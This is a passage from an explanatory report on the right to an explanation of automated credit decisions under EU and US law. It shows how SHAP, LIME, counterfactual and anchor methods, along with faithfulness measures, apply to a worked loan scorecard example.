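The AI Act's wording addresses a gap shown by the scorecard example. If a blacklist or a loan officer determined the outcome instead of the score, a full account of "the role of the AI system" would have to include that fact.

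But Article 86 applies only if the software counts as an AI system under the Act, which defines one partly by its ability to infer how to generate outputs. A lender could argue that a scorecard this simple doesn't infer anything because it only applies fixed deductions. The credit directive covers automated processing of any kind, so it would apply either way.

A credit applicant may also get little from Article 86 because, under paragraph 3, the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere (European Commission, *Article 86*). BEUC, the European consumer organisation, reads this strictly in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR explanation does. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc likewise expects the right to have limited practical effect because of the GDPR.

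By the same reasoning, Article 86 may give way to the credit directive whenever a lender uses automated processing to assess an applicant. But the words "to the extent" leave room for a narrower reading, under which the applicant could still use Article 86 to ask about anything the directive doesn't cover. The directive also takes effect through national law, so an applicant may find it hard to enforce against a private lender if her country has been slow to adopt it. It would be odd if Article 86 then gave way to a right she could not use.

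Article 86 matters more outside credit. Suppose a company uses AI to rank job applicants and a recruiter genuinely chooses among the top ten. The decision isn't solely automated, and no equivalent of the credit directive covers hiring. An applicant ranked eleventh could rely on Article 86.

BEUC argues that such an explanation should contain enough information for people to recognise a possible breach of the law, such as a lack of effective human oversight. It also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse a request for an explanation. These are proposals for future guidelines. Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful explanations" but does not include these details.

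### Has Article 86 started to apply?

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act to give organisations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. Many people therefore came to think that all the high-risk rules had been postponed.

The amended Article 113, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Those sections classify systems as high-risk and set out the duties of the organisations that build and use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment to Article 113 does not mention. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns against assuming a blanket delay and advises organisations to check the date of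 each obligation.

According to the text of the Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives this date, as did a consumer manual that Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) published before the amendment. The European Commission's page shows the article's consolidated text but no date for it.

The right has formally existed since August, but it may not help anyone yet. Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the provision that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is among those postponed. A company could argue that no system has that status before December 2027. The obvious reply is that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, so it is already clear which systems it covers.

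Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the postponed date, unless the design of those systems changes significantly from then on. "Operators" includes organisations that only use a system, such as lenders, and the exemption refers to the whole Regulation except its prohibited practices. Read literally, it would cover every Annex III system in use today. A lender that never significantly redesigned its system might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

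A court might interpret the exemption more narrowly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the exemption as letting companies continue to supply an unchanged design without additional obligations. That makes sense for duties that a company could meet only by rebuilding a product, but a company can usually explain a decision to the person it affects without rebuilding anything. However, this argument relies on the exemption's purpose, and the exemption's wording favours the company.

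IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (June 2026) reported that the Commission and the EU's data protection board were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, with a final version possible by the end of the year. Until the relationship between the two laws is clear, a refused credit applicant would do better to rely on the credit directive or the GDPR.

### Enforcement in Europe

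Regulators have fined companies under the GDPR for inadequate explanations. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its algorithm rejected a credit card application from a man with a high income and a good credit record. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms and would not say what had counted against him. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for giving inadequate answers to several customers with good credit whose applications it had automatically refused.

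Both cases came from people who had reason to think the refusal was a mistake. An applicant with a poor record is less likely to suspect anything and complain, even if the lender's explanation is just as vague.

Courts have also examined whether a human really took part in a decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's decisions to remove drivers whom it suspected of fraud. Uber pointed to the staff who had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, so the decisions still counted as automated. A lender therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having an officer click "confirm" on every score.

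### Principal reasons in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor that turns down an applicant either to give specific reasons or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a neural network, a scorecard or a bank manager made the decision.

The creditor has to state the "principal reasons". Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the required score isn't enough, so "you scored 580 and we require 650" would be insufficient. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must also accurately describe factors that the creditor actually considered. The creditor therefore could not lawfully give the refused applicant "unstable employment" as a reason, because the scorecard has no such factor. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is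 unlikely to help, and it does not require the creditor to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

The explanation "Low income, high card use, short credit history" would probably comply. It is specific, accurate and short, but the applicant wouldn't learn from it what would change the decision. An American applicant can therefore get less information than in the European Court's example, where she would learn how varying her data would change the result. However, she doesn't have to show that the decision was automated.

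Even choosing the principal reason can be difficult. The commentary accepts methods that compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average among other applicants, such as those who only just passed. This works well when each factor has its own points. On the lender's scorecard, 30 of the points she lost come from the combination of low income and high card use. If the lender assigns them to income, she lost 70 points for income and 30 for card use, so income is the main reason for her refusal. If it assigns them to card use, she lost 60 points for card use and 40 for income, so card use becomes the main reason even though the model is the same.

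The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, addressed complex models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03 it stated that a creditor can't excuse itself by claiming its technology is too opaque to understand. It also noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that creditors had to be able to validate those approximations, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. On this view, using some opaque models for credit decisions could be unlawful, because nobody could give reliable reasons for refusing an applicant.

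Regulation B comes with a sample form that lists common reasons for refusing or cutting credit. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned creditors not to tick the closest reason if it missed the real one. For example, if an algorithm refused someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. If a lender cut someone's credit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

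In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute and Regulation B still require creditors to give applicants specific and accurate reasons, but the withdrawal removed the agency's published view that an opaque model does not excuse a creditor from giving them. A court could reach the same conclusion from the regulation alone, but applicants now have less official support to cite against a creditor who argues otherwise.

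States can add their own duties. Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has drafted rules to accompany it.

### From legal words to tests

Developers who have to comply with these laws need a more definite standard than "meaningful". Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) tried to provide one in *How should AI decisions be explained?* by working out which properties an explanation method would need under several areas of European law, including data protection, product safety and the duties of company directors. They found that different laws require different properties, and that current methods did not fully satisfy them, mainly because these methods could not ensure that an explanation was correct or indicate how confident one should be in it.

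The rights described here can similarly be translated into tests. None of the tests below is official, but a lender could run all of them.

| Legal wording | Property | A test for the lender's refusal letter |
|---|---|---|
| "Actually applied" (CJEU) | Faithfulness | Change the inputs that the letter cites, and see whether the score changes as the letter implies |
| A variation that would have led to a different result (CJEU) | Correct counterfactual explanations | Enter the changed data, and see whether the model approves the loan |
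| "Concise" and "intelligible" (GDPR) | Ease of understanding | Give the letter to applicants, and ask them to predict decisions on new cases |
| "Role of the AI system" (AI Act) | Coverage of the whole procedure | Compare the letter with the records of blacklists and staff decisions |
| "Principal reasons" (Regulation B) | Faithfulness and sound selection | Check that the model scored each factor and that the letter omits no more important one |

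Dun & Bradstreet's account would have failed the faithfulness test. The Vienna court did not need to understand the model to see that the account didn't match the refusal.

Under these tests, a letter can comply with one law but fall short of another. The bare list of three reasons passes the American test, but it doesn't say what change would have led to a different decision, and it gives applicants too little information to predict new cases. The sentence "with a sufficient income, you would have got the loan" passes the counterfactual test but omits two of the three factors that the scorecard used.

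The laws do not specify how accurate an explanation must be. This matters most for opaque models, where a post-hoc explanation might be right about most applicants and wrong about some. The phrase "actually applied" suggests that an explanation must be correct for the person who receives it, however well the method performs on average. To apply that standard, a regulator would have to test explanations case by case instead of approving a method once and accepting every explanation it produces.

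## How explanations are computed

When a model is opaque, organisations usually meet explainability requirements with post-hoc methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations as the main examples and cite a British survey in which SHAP and measures of feature importance were the methods financial firms used most. The lender's scorecard is simple enough to explain without these methods, so readers can learn how they work by checking their results against the table of eight scores.

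### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a feature attribution method based on game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a sum of money fairly among players who had earned it together. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a comparison case, called the baseline.

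The baseline is an applicant with no marks, who scores 700. The refused applicant scores 580, leaving 120 points to divide among her three marks. Her short history lowers her score by 20 points regardless of her other marks. It is harder to assign points to her low income, because it lowers her score by 40 points if her card use is low and 70 if it is high. Shapley's solution is to add the marks one at a time, record how much each lowers the score when it is added, and average those amounts for each mark over every possible order.

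| Order in which the marks arrive | Low income | High card use | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, card use, history | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Income, history, card use | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| History, income, card use | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Card use, income, history | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Card use, history, income | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| History, card use, income | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| **Average** | **55** | **45** | **20** |

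Whichever of income and card use arrives later takes the whole joint penalty of 30 points. Each arrives later in half of the orders, so each ends up with 15 of the 30. The general formula for the share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the number of points lost when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's. The right-hand bracket is how many more points are lost when feature i is added to S, and the fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. For income, S can be empty, card use alone, history alone, or both, so the sum is 1/3 × 40 + 1/6 × 70 + 1/6 × 40 + 1/3 × 70 = 55.

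The three shares add up to 120. Lundberg and Lee call this additivity property "local accuracy" and add two others. Under "missingness", a feature absent from the case gets no share. Under "consistency", if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, that feature's share must not fall. They proved that among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties.

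The theorem only concerns how to divide a total once someone has fixed that total and decided what an absent feature means. It also assumes that a sum is a suitable way to describe the model, which is questionable when two features interact. The 55 points for income are income's share of the gap, and they do not predict how her score would change if she earned more. If her income were sufficient and nothing else changed, her score would rise by 70 points.

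The even split of the joint penalty also has a more practical derivation. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) set out to explain credit refusals at the American bank Wells Fargo. They measured a factor's effect with the other factor at the refused applicant's value, then with it at an approved applicant's value, and averaged the two results. With more factors, the same reasoning led them to Shapley's formula.

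The computation needed to apply the formula exactly grows quickly, because each additional feature doubles the number of combinations to run. Three features need eight runs of the model, and thirty need over a billion. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews ways to reduce this work, including sampling combinations at random and exploiting the structure of particular kinds of model. Another way is to group features. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, group the features in a simulated credit file into six blocks, so each comparison needs only 64 runs. Grouping also keeps the program from creating impossible applicants, for example by changing someone's card balance but not the percentage of her limit in use.

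### Local surrogates

A curve looks nearly straight if you zoom in far enough. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea in LIME, which is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME replaces the opaque model with a simple one, a surrogate, that has to be right only about cases resembling the one in question. It has four steps:

1. Create many variants of the case by changing some of its features at random.
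2. Run the opaque model on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks quickly as it becomes less like the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with only a few features, to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

For the refused applicant, suppose each variant keeps each of her marks with probability 0.8 and otherwise drops it. This builds the weights into the sampling, since variants close to her simply turn up more often. About half of them (51 percent) are identical to her, and fewer than 1 percent have lost all three marks. The linear formula that fits best is:

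score ≈ 719.2 − 64L − 54C − 20H

LIME therefore gives 64 points for income, 54 for card use and 20 for history. History gets the same number as under SHAP because it does not interact with anything. The other two numbers are higher because LIME uses variants close to the applicant. Of these, 80 percent have high card use, so low income adds the joint penalty 80 percent of the time, and income gets 40 + 0.8 × 30 = 64. SHAP adds card use before income in only half of the orders, so income gets 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 55.

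The 0.8 is arbitrary. If each variant kept each mark with probability 0.5, LIME would give 55, 45 and 20, the same as SHAP. As the probability approaches 1, the coefficients approach 70, 60 and 20, which are the gains from removing each mark by itself.

LIME's numbers also lack additivity. They sum to 138, although only 120 points separate the applicant from someone with no marks. The fitted formula gives her 581.2, close to her real score of 580. But it gives 645.2 to an otherwise identical applicant with sufficient income, who scores 650 on the real scorecard and is approved. Anyone using the formula to predict decisions would expect the lender to refuse that person.

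Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression computes Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights, and they named this method Kernel SHAP. With three features, these weights require the surrogate to match the scores of the applicant and the baseline exactly, and the other six profiles count equally. Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's original weights by rule of thumb, so LIME in its usual form does not produce Shapley values.

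A program can try all eight versions of this applicant, but a model with hundreds of features has far too many variants. LIME then has to rely on a random sample, so two runs on the same person may give somewhat different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. Speed is less of a problem. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues explained one output of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variants.

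They also acknowledged that if a model's output curves sharply even near the case being explained, there may be no straight line that describes it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits its own sample and showing users the result. Nair and colleagues raise a related objection about credit decisions. An approved applicant may be so unlike the refused one that a line fitted around the refused applicant's case describes the difference between them poorly.

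LIME can still be very useful to developers, who want clues more than exact shares. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The explanation for one post revealed a flaw that was not apparent from the accuracy figure. The program was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

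### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant may care less about how to divide 120 points than about what would have got her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who earned £30,000 and was refused a loan. The explanation is "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

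To find such a statement, a program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would make the model approve her. If x is her data and x′ is the changed version, the program minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ 650. The program has only a few changes to try for the refused applicant.

| What changes | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 650 | Approved |
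| Card use | 640 | Refused |
| History | 600 | Refused |
| Card use and history | 660 | Approved |

The remaining possibilities combine a sufficient income with further improvements. The lender would approve those applicants too, but those improvements are unnecessary. So exactly two counterfactuals contain no unnecessary changes: a sufficient income, or low card use together with a longer history.

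Which change is smaller depends on how the program measures distance. If it counts the features that change, the income route is smaller, because it changes one feature and the other route changes two. But the program could equally well measure effort. If the lender counted a rise in income as three units and each of the other changes as one, the route through cards and history would be smaller, at two units instead of three. Real amounts make the comparison harder, because somebody has to decide how many months of credit history are equivalent to £1,000 of income. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and note that philosophers have long argued, without agreeing, about how to compare the distances of possible worlds.

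An explanation is actionable if it includes only changes that the person can make. The usual method is to fix some features, such as age, during the search and let others change in only one direction, since waiting cannot shorten a credit history. If the applicant lives on a fixed pension, the search must hold her income constant, and the only answer it then returns is to change her cards and credit history.

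A counterfactual also assumes that everything outside the named features stays constant, but in practice changing one feature may change others. Someone who takes a better-paid job may have to move house, and if the model uses addresses, both changes would affect its score. Wachter and colleagues suggest varying connected features together, such as income and career. More generally, they recommend giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest one, and considering what the person can change. A letter could describe both of the applicant's routes in two sentences.

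Wachter and colleagues emphasise that a counterfactual can be correct without explaining the model's internal logic. It describes how the output depends on facts about the applicant, so it is short, easy to check, and reveals little about the model. Wachter and colleagues also hoped that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions, but Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider them of limited use for this.

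### Anchors

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe anchors as an improved version of LIME. An anchor is a set of the applicant's features that is sufficient for the decision, so changing the other features will almost never alter it. "Low income and high card use" is an anchor for the refusal, because the lender refuses an applicant with both features whether her history is short or long. "Low income and short history" is another. High card use and a short history are not sufficient, because an applicant with both and an adequate income scores 650.

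Search programs usually accept a rule as an anchor if it holds for a high proportion of sampled cases, such as 95 percent, rather than all of them. Suppose a program keeps the applicant's low income fixed and removes each of the other two marks independently 20 percent of the time. The lender approves only when both are removed, which happens in 4 percent of cases, so "low income" would pass as an anchor with 96 percent precision. This rule is shorter, but it wrongly predicts rejection for every applicant whose only mark is low income.

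### The choice of baseline

SHAP gave 55, 45 and 20 because it compared her with an applicant who had no marks. Suppose that most of the lender's customers use their cards heavily, and that SHAP instead compares her with a typical customer, who has high card use but a sufficient income and a long history. That customer scores 670, so the gap is 90 points. Income accounts for 70 of them and history for 20. Card use accounts for none because it is the same for both people.

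Other baselines change the picture again:

| The applicant compared with someone who has | Gap | Low income | High card use | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 120 | 55 | 45 | 20 |
| High card use only | 90 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Low income only | 80 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| High card use and short history | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model and the same applicant, and every row adds up correctly, but the share for income ranges from 0 to 70. The lender could make income the only reason for the refusal, or not a reason at all, by choosing whom to compare her with.

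Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly compare refused applicants with someone whose values are close to the best possible, and suggest that median values might be more reasonable. They also consider using the nearest point at which the lender would approve. For this applicant, that is someone like her but with a high enough income, as in the last row of the table. This comparison is the most favourable for the applicant, but it differs from person to person, so a lender may find it hard to justify to many customers at once.

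Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a baseline close to the approval threshold. A refusal notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, and people who only just passed show what approval required. The argument is good, but it does not single out one baseline. On the lender's scorecard, people who only just passed include some with 650 points, who have high card use and a short history, and some with 660, whose only weakness is low income. If the two groups are equally common, averaging their rows gives 35 points for income, 30 for card use and 10 for history. If the 660-point group is twice as common, card use overtakes income, by 40 points to about 23.

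Using simulated credit files, Sudjianto and Burakov found that the choice of comparison group affected explanations much more than errors in the model did. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant as measured by the model. Switching from random to similar people changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula for default risk, which they had written, changed it for about 7 percent.

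In one of Sudjianto and Burakov's cases, an applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 percent of the available card limit. The randomly chosen comparison group also used 53 percent on average, so card debt hardly counted and late payments were the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27 percent of their limits on average, so card debt became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so large, so most reversals are milder.

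Many versions of SHAP average over a population instead of using a single baseline, which requires choosing how to fill in the features absent from a combination. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the model's expected output given the known features. If someone's income is known to be low, this means estimating her card use from that of other people with low incomes. A common shortcut is to draw the missing values from everyone, regardless of what is known. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches generally agree only when the features are independent.

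Suppose the lender also records postcodes, which it does not use in its scorecard, and that all its low-income applicants, and no others, live in one postcode area. Learning an applicant's postcode then changes the expected score by the same amount as learning their income. The original definition therefore gives income and postcode equal shares, although postcode has no effect on the score, while the shortcut gives postcode a share of zero.

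### One refusal, several answers

The results for the applicant differ because each method answers a different question.

| Method | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, against an applicant with no marks | How should the 120 points between them be divided among her marks? | Income 55, card use 45, history 20 |
| LIME, keeping each mark with probability 0.8 | How much does each mark tend to cost among cases close to hers? | Income 64, card use 54, history 20 |
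| Counterfactual search | What is the least that would have had to differ for approval? | Income, or card use and history together |
| Anchors | Which of her marks are enough for a refusal whatever the others are? | Low income with either other mark |

Zhong separates the questions "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to", and notes that they call for different evidence. Sudjianto and Burakov also ask how much an item in a credit file changes the risk of default once the lender knows everything else in the file, which is a question about the world rather than the model. High card use may lower an applicant's score by many points but add little to what the lender knows if her late payments already show that she is short of money.

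A request to "explain the decision" does not specify which of these questions to answer. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes attributions should report the choices behind them, including the baseline and the neighbourhood of cases. Whether a given answer accurately describes the model is a separate question.

### From numbers to a refusal notice

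American lenders, who have to tell refused applicants the principal reasons, can turn any of these attributions into a notice in three steps. They rank the contributions, keep the largest few and replace each with a standard phrase. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, allows the phrases to be very brief. For instance, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The refused applicant might therefore receive this:

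*Principal reasons for our decision: income; credit card balances; length of credit history.*

The notice omits the numbers, so the applicant can't tell which method was used. LIME's 64, 54 and 20 would have produced the same words in the same order as SHAP's 55, 45 and 20. The notice also omits the baseline, which determined what is on the list. If the lender had compared her with a typical customer who uses cards heavily, the notice would have mentioned only income and credit history. If she lives on a fixed pension, that notice would leave out her card balances, which she has to pay off before this lender will approve her.

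Shortening the list of reasons can also mislead applicants when features interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a lender that gives two reasons. A short credit history and high card use together add 4 units to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley's method assigns 2 units each to the history and the card use, so the notice names late payments and enquiries instead. Yet correcting either the history or the card use would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either of the named reasons. If the card balance on file were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

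Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that lenders should rank features by what each would change alone. If an applicant has two marks and either one is enough to trigger a penalty, removing just one changes nothing, so that method would give neither mark any weight even though the applicant was penalized.

Printing the numbers would not tell the applicant which changes would get her the loan. Suppose a second lender also requires 650 points, but its scorecard has no joint penalty. It starts at 700 and deducts 55 points for low income, 45 for high card use and 20 for a short history. The applicant again scores 580, and SHAP gives the same three contributions when she is compared with an applicant with no marks. At the second lender, a sufficient income would raise her score only to 635, and paying off her cards and waiting for a longer history would raise it only to 645. She would be refused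 again in both cases, whereas either change would get her the loan at the first lender. If both lenders sent her their scores, contributions, baselines and thresholds, the two notices would be identical, and she could not tell which lender was worth going back to.

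## Whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly represents how the model behaves, whether or not the decision was right. It is plausible if it looks right to its reader, which depends on what the reader expects. The model may work differently from what the reader expects, so people cannot judge faithfulness by how convincing an explanation sounds. LIME's explanation of the program that sorted posts about religion by words such as "Posting" was valuable because it was faithful and implausible, and a developer who kept only plausible explanations would have discarded it.

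### Explanations that look right

Researchers who study image models learned this early. They often use saliency maps as explanations, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's output. If a map highlighted the bird in a photograph, people tended to conclude that the network had based its output on the bird.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this without needing to know the correct map. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This removes what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. In another test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95 percent of those images. It did no better than guessing on new images. A map that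 explains how a network connects images with labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Some methods passed, including the plain gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, gave a mixed result. Its signed values lost their correlation with the original map almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps.

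Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that a form of Guided BackProp passes a modified check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how one randomises the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the test as a routine check on a new image model. The test can expose a method that ignores the model, but a method can respond to every weight and still describe the model wrongly.

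### Three measures of faithfulness

Researchers usually test how faithful an explanation is by changing the input and comparing the model's response with what the explanation implies. Let s(x) be the strength of the model's support for its output on input x. For a refusal, s(x) can be the number of points the applicant lost, which is 120 for the refused applicant.

Yeh and colleagues proposed *infidelity* in 2019 for explanations that give each feature a number. If φ is the list of numbers and I is a change to the input, then

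infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ·I is the change in the output that the explanation predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. A perfect score is zero.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures in 2020 for explanations that name a set of reasons, R:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

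A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the reasons alone reproduce most of the output. Comprehensiveness should be high, which means the output depends heavily on the reasons.

Suppose the lender's letter gives "low income" as the only reason. Without the low income mark, the applicant would have lost 50 points, so comprehensiveness is 120 − 50 = 70. With only the low income mark, she would have lost 40, so sufficiency is 120 − 40 = 80. The joint penalty applies only when the applicant has both low income and high card use, so it is included in the 70 points but not in the 40.

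| Reasons in the letter | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 70 | 80 |
| High card use | 60 | 90 |
| Short history | 20 | 100 |
| Low income, short history | 90 | 60 |
| Low income, high card use | 100 | 20 |
| All three | 120 | 0 |
| Unstable employment | 0 | 120 |

Adding a true reason never makes an explanation do worse on this measure, so a lender could get a perfect result by listing everything. A list of hundreds of features would be useless to the applicant, so people usually compare lists of the same length.

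The table also shows points rather than the decision the applicant received. It makes low income with a short history look much less sufficient for refusal than low income with high card use, but the lender refuses anyone who has either pair.

Infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes, so LIME can be more faithful than SHAP under one test and less faithful under another. If the tester removes one mark at a time, the score improves by 70, 60 or 20 points. SHAP predicts 55, 45 and 20, which is 15 points too low for each of the first two marks, so its infidelity is 150. LIME predicts 64, 54 and 20, which is only 6 points too low for each of those marks, so its infidelity is 24. If the tester instead removes all three marks together, the score improves by 120 points. SHAP predicts this exactly, so its infidelity is 0, while LIME's prediction is 18 points too high, so its infidelity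 is 324.

### One model, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues proved with a small example that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their model has four features, A to D, and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. With only two features present, the score is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D.

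Three explanations compete. Each gives the features numbers, and the two highest numbers determine which features it names as reasons.

| Numbers for A, B, C, D | Reasons | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

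The top explanation predicts the effect of each single removal, so its infidelity is zero, but it has the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the three. A and B alone produce a score of only 1, so sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. Removing them leaves C and D with a score of 6, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14. B and C have the best sufficiency because they keep the highest score on their own. C and D have the best comprehensiveness because the score falls almost to zero without them.

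The model is fully known here, so better data or more computing power wouldn't settle which explanation is the most faithful. It is also fairly ordinary, in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The difficulty comes from features that affect the score in combination, as low income and high card use do.

### Choosing a measure for refusal letters

Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone who measures faithfulness makes three choices, often without stating them: how to read the explanation as a claim about the model, which changed inputs to compare, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrote eight published measures in terms of these choices.

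It is easy to overlook that an explanation can be read as more than one claim. "We refused you because of your low income" could mean that the refusal depended on her income, which is true because she would have scored 650 with a sufficient income. It could also mean that low income was enough for a refusal, which is false because an applicant whose only mark is low income scores 660. Comprehensiveness tests something like the first reading, and sufficiency tests something like the second. The method of combining results also matters. If a lender doubled all of SHAP's numbers, a measure based on correlation would not change, although the numbers would now be badly wrong as predictions of points.

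On this view, the measures disagree because what counts as "faithful" depends on the setting in which people use the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues applied this idea to American refusal notices, using a procedure that Nair and colleagues designed at Wells Fargo. The procedure, for which the bank later sought a patent, ranks factors by their Shapley values and names the largest few as the principal reasons.

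They showed that this ranking is equivalent to ranking by a particular measure of faithfulness. The tester replaces groups of the applicant's factors with those of an approved reference applicant and records how much the score improves each time. The measure is the correlation between those improvements and the share of the notice's reasons that the tester replaced. For the lender's scorecard, the reference applicant has no marks, and the tester tries six groups with equal weight (three single marks and three pairs). A notice naming low income and high card use has a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.34 for low income and short history, and 0.11 for high card use and short history.

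They then asked whether the form of the notice, the rules about it and its purposes justify this measure. All three give fairly clear reasons to choose a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. The bank's procedure permits this, but Nair and colleagues' own illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on each feature.

The answer is much less clear for joint effects. Dividing a joint penalty between two factors avoids counting it twice, which is a reason to use Shapley values. But notices are also meant to help people find errors and improve their applications, and a divided penalty can hide the factor most worth correcting. The official commentary requires lenders to give the real principal reasons but doesn't specify how to treat joint effects. Congress also wanted notices to deter discrimination by making lenders explain themselves. That purpose requires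 true reasons, but it doesn't determine how to rank them.

The setting therefore partly determined one choice and left another open. Shanklin and colleagues deferred the remaining choices, about what to reward and how to combine the results, to future work. This is a modest success for a case with an unusually detailed legal background, and a hospital or an employer would have less guidance.

Shanklin and colleagues cite two papers with harsher conclusions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) judged some faithfulness measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Azzolin and colleagues (2025) doubt that faithfulness is a sensible goal at all, at least for networks that process graphs. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reject explaining a system's predictions afterwards and want experts to verify them instead. If a second model were completely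 faithful to an opaque one, they argue, it would equal the original, and the original would not have been opaque.

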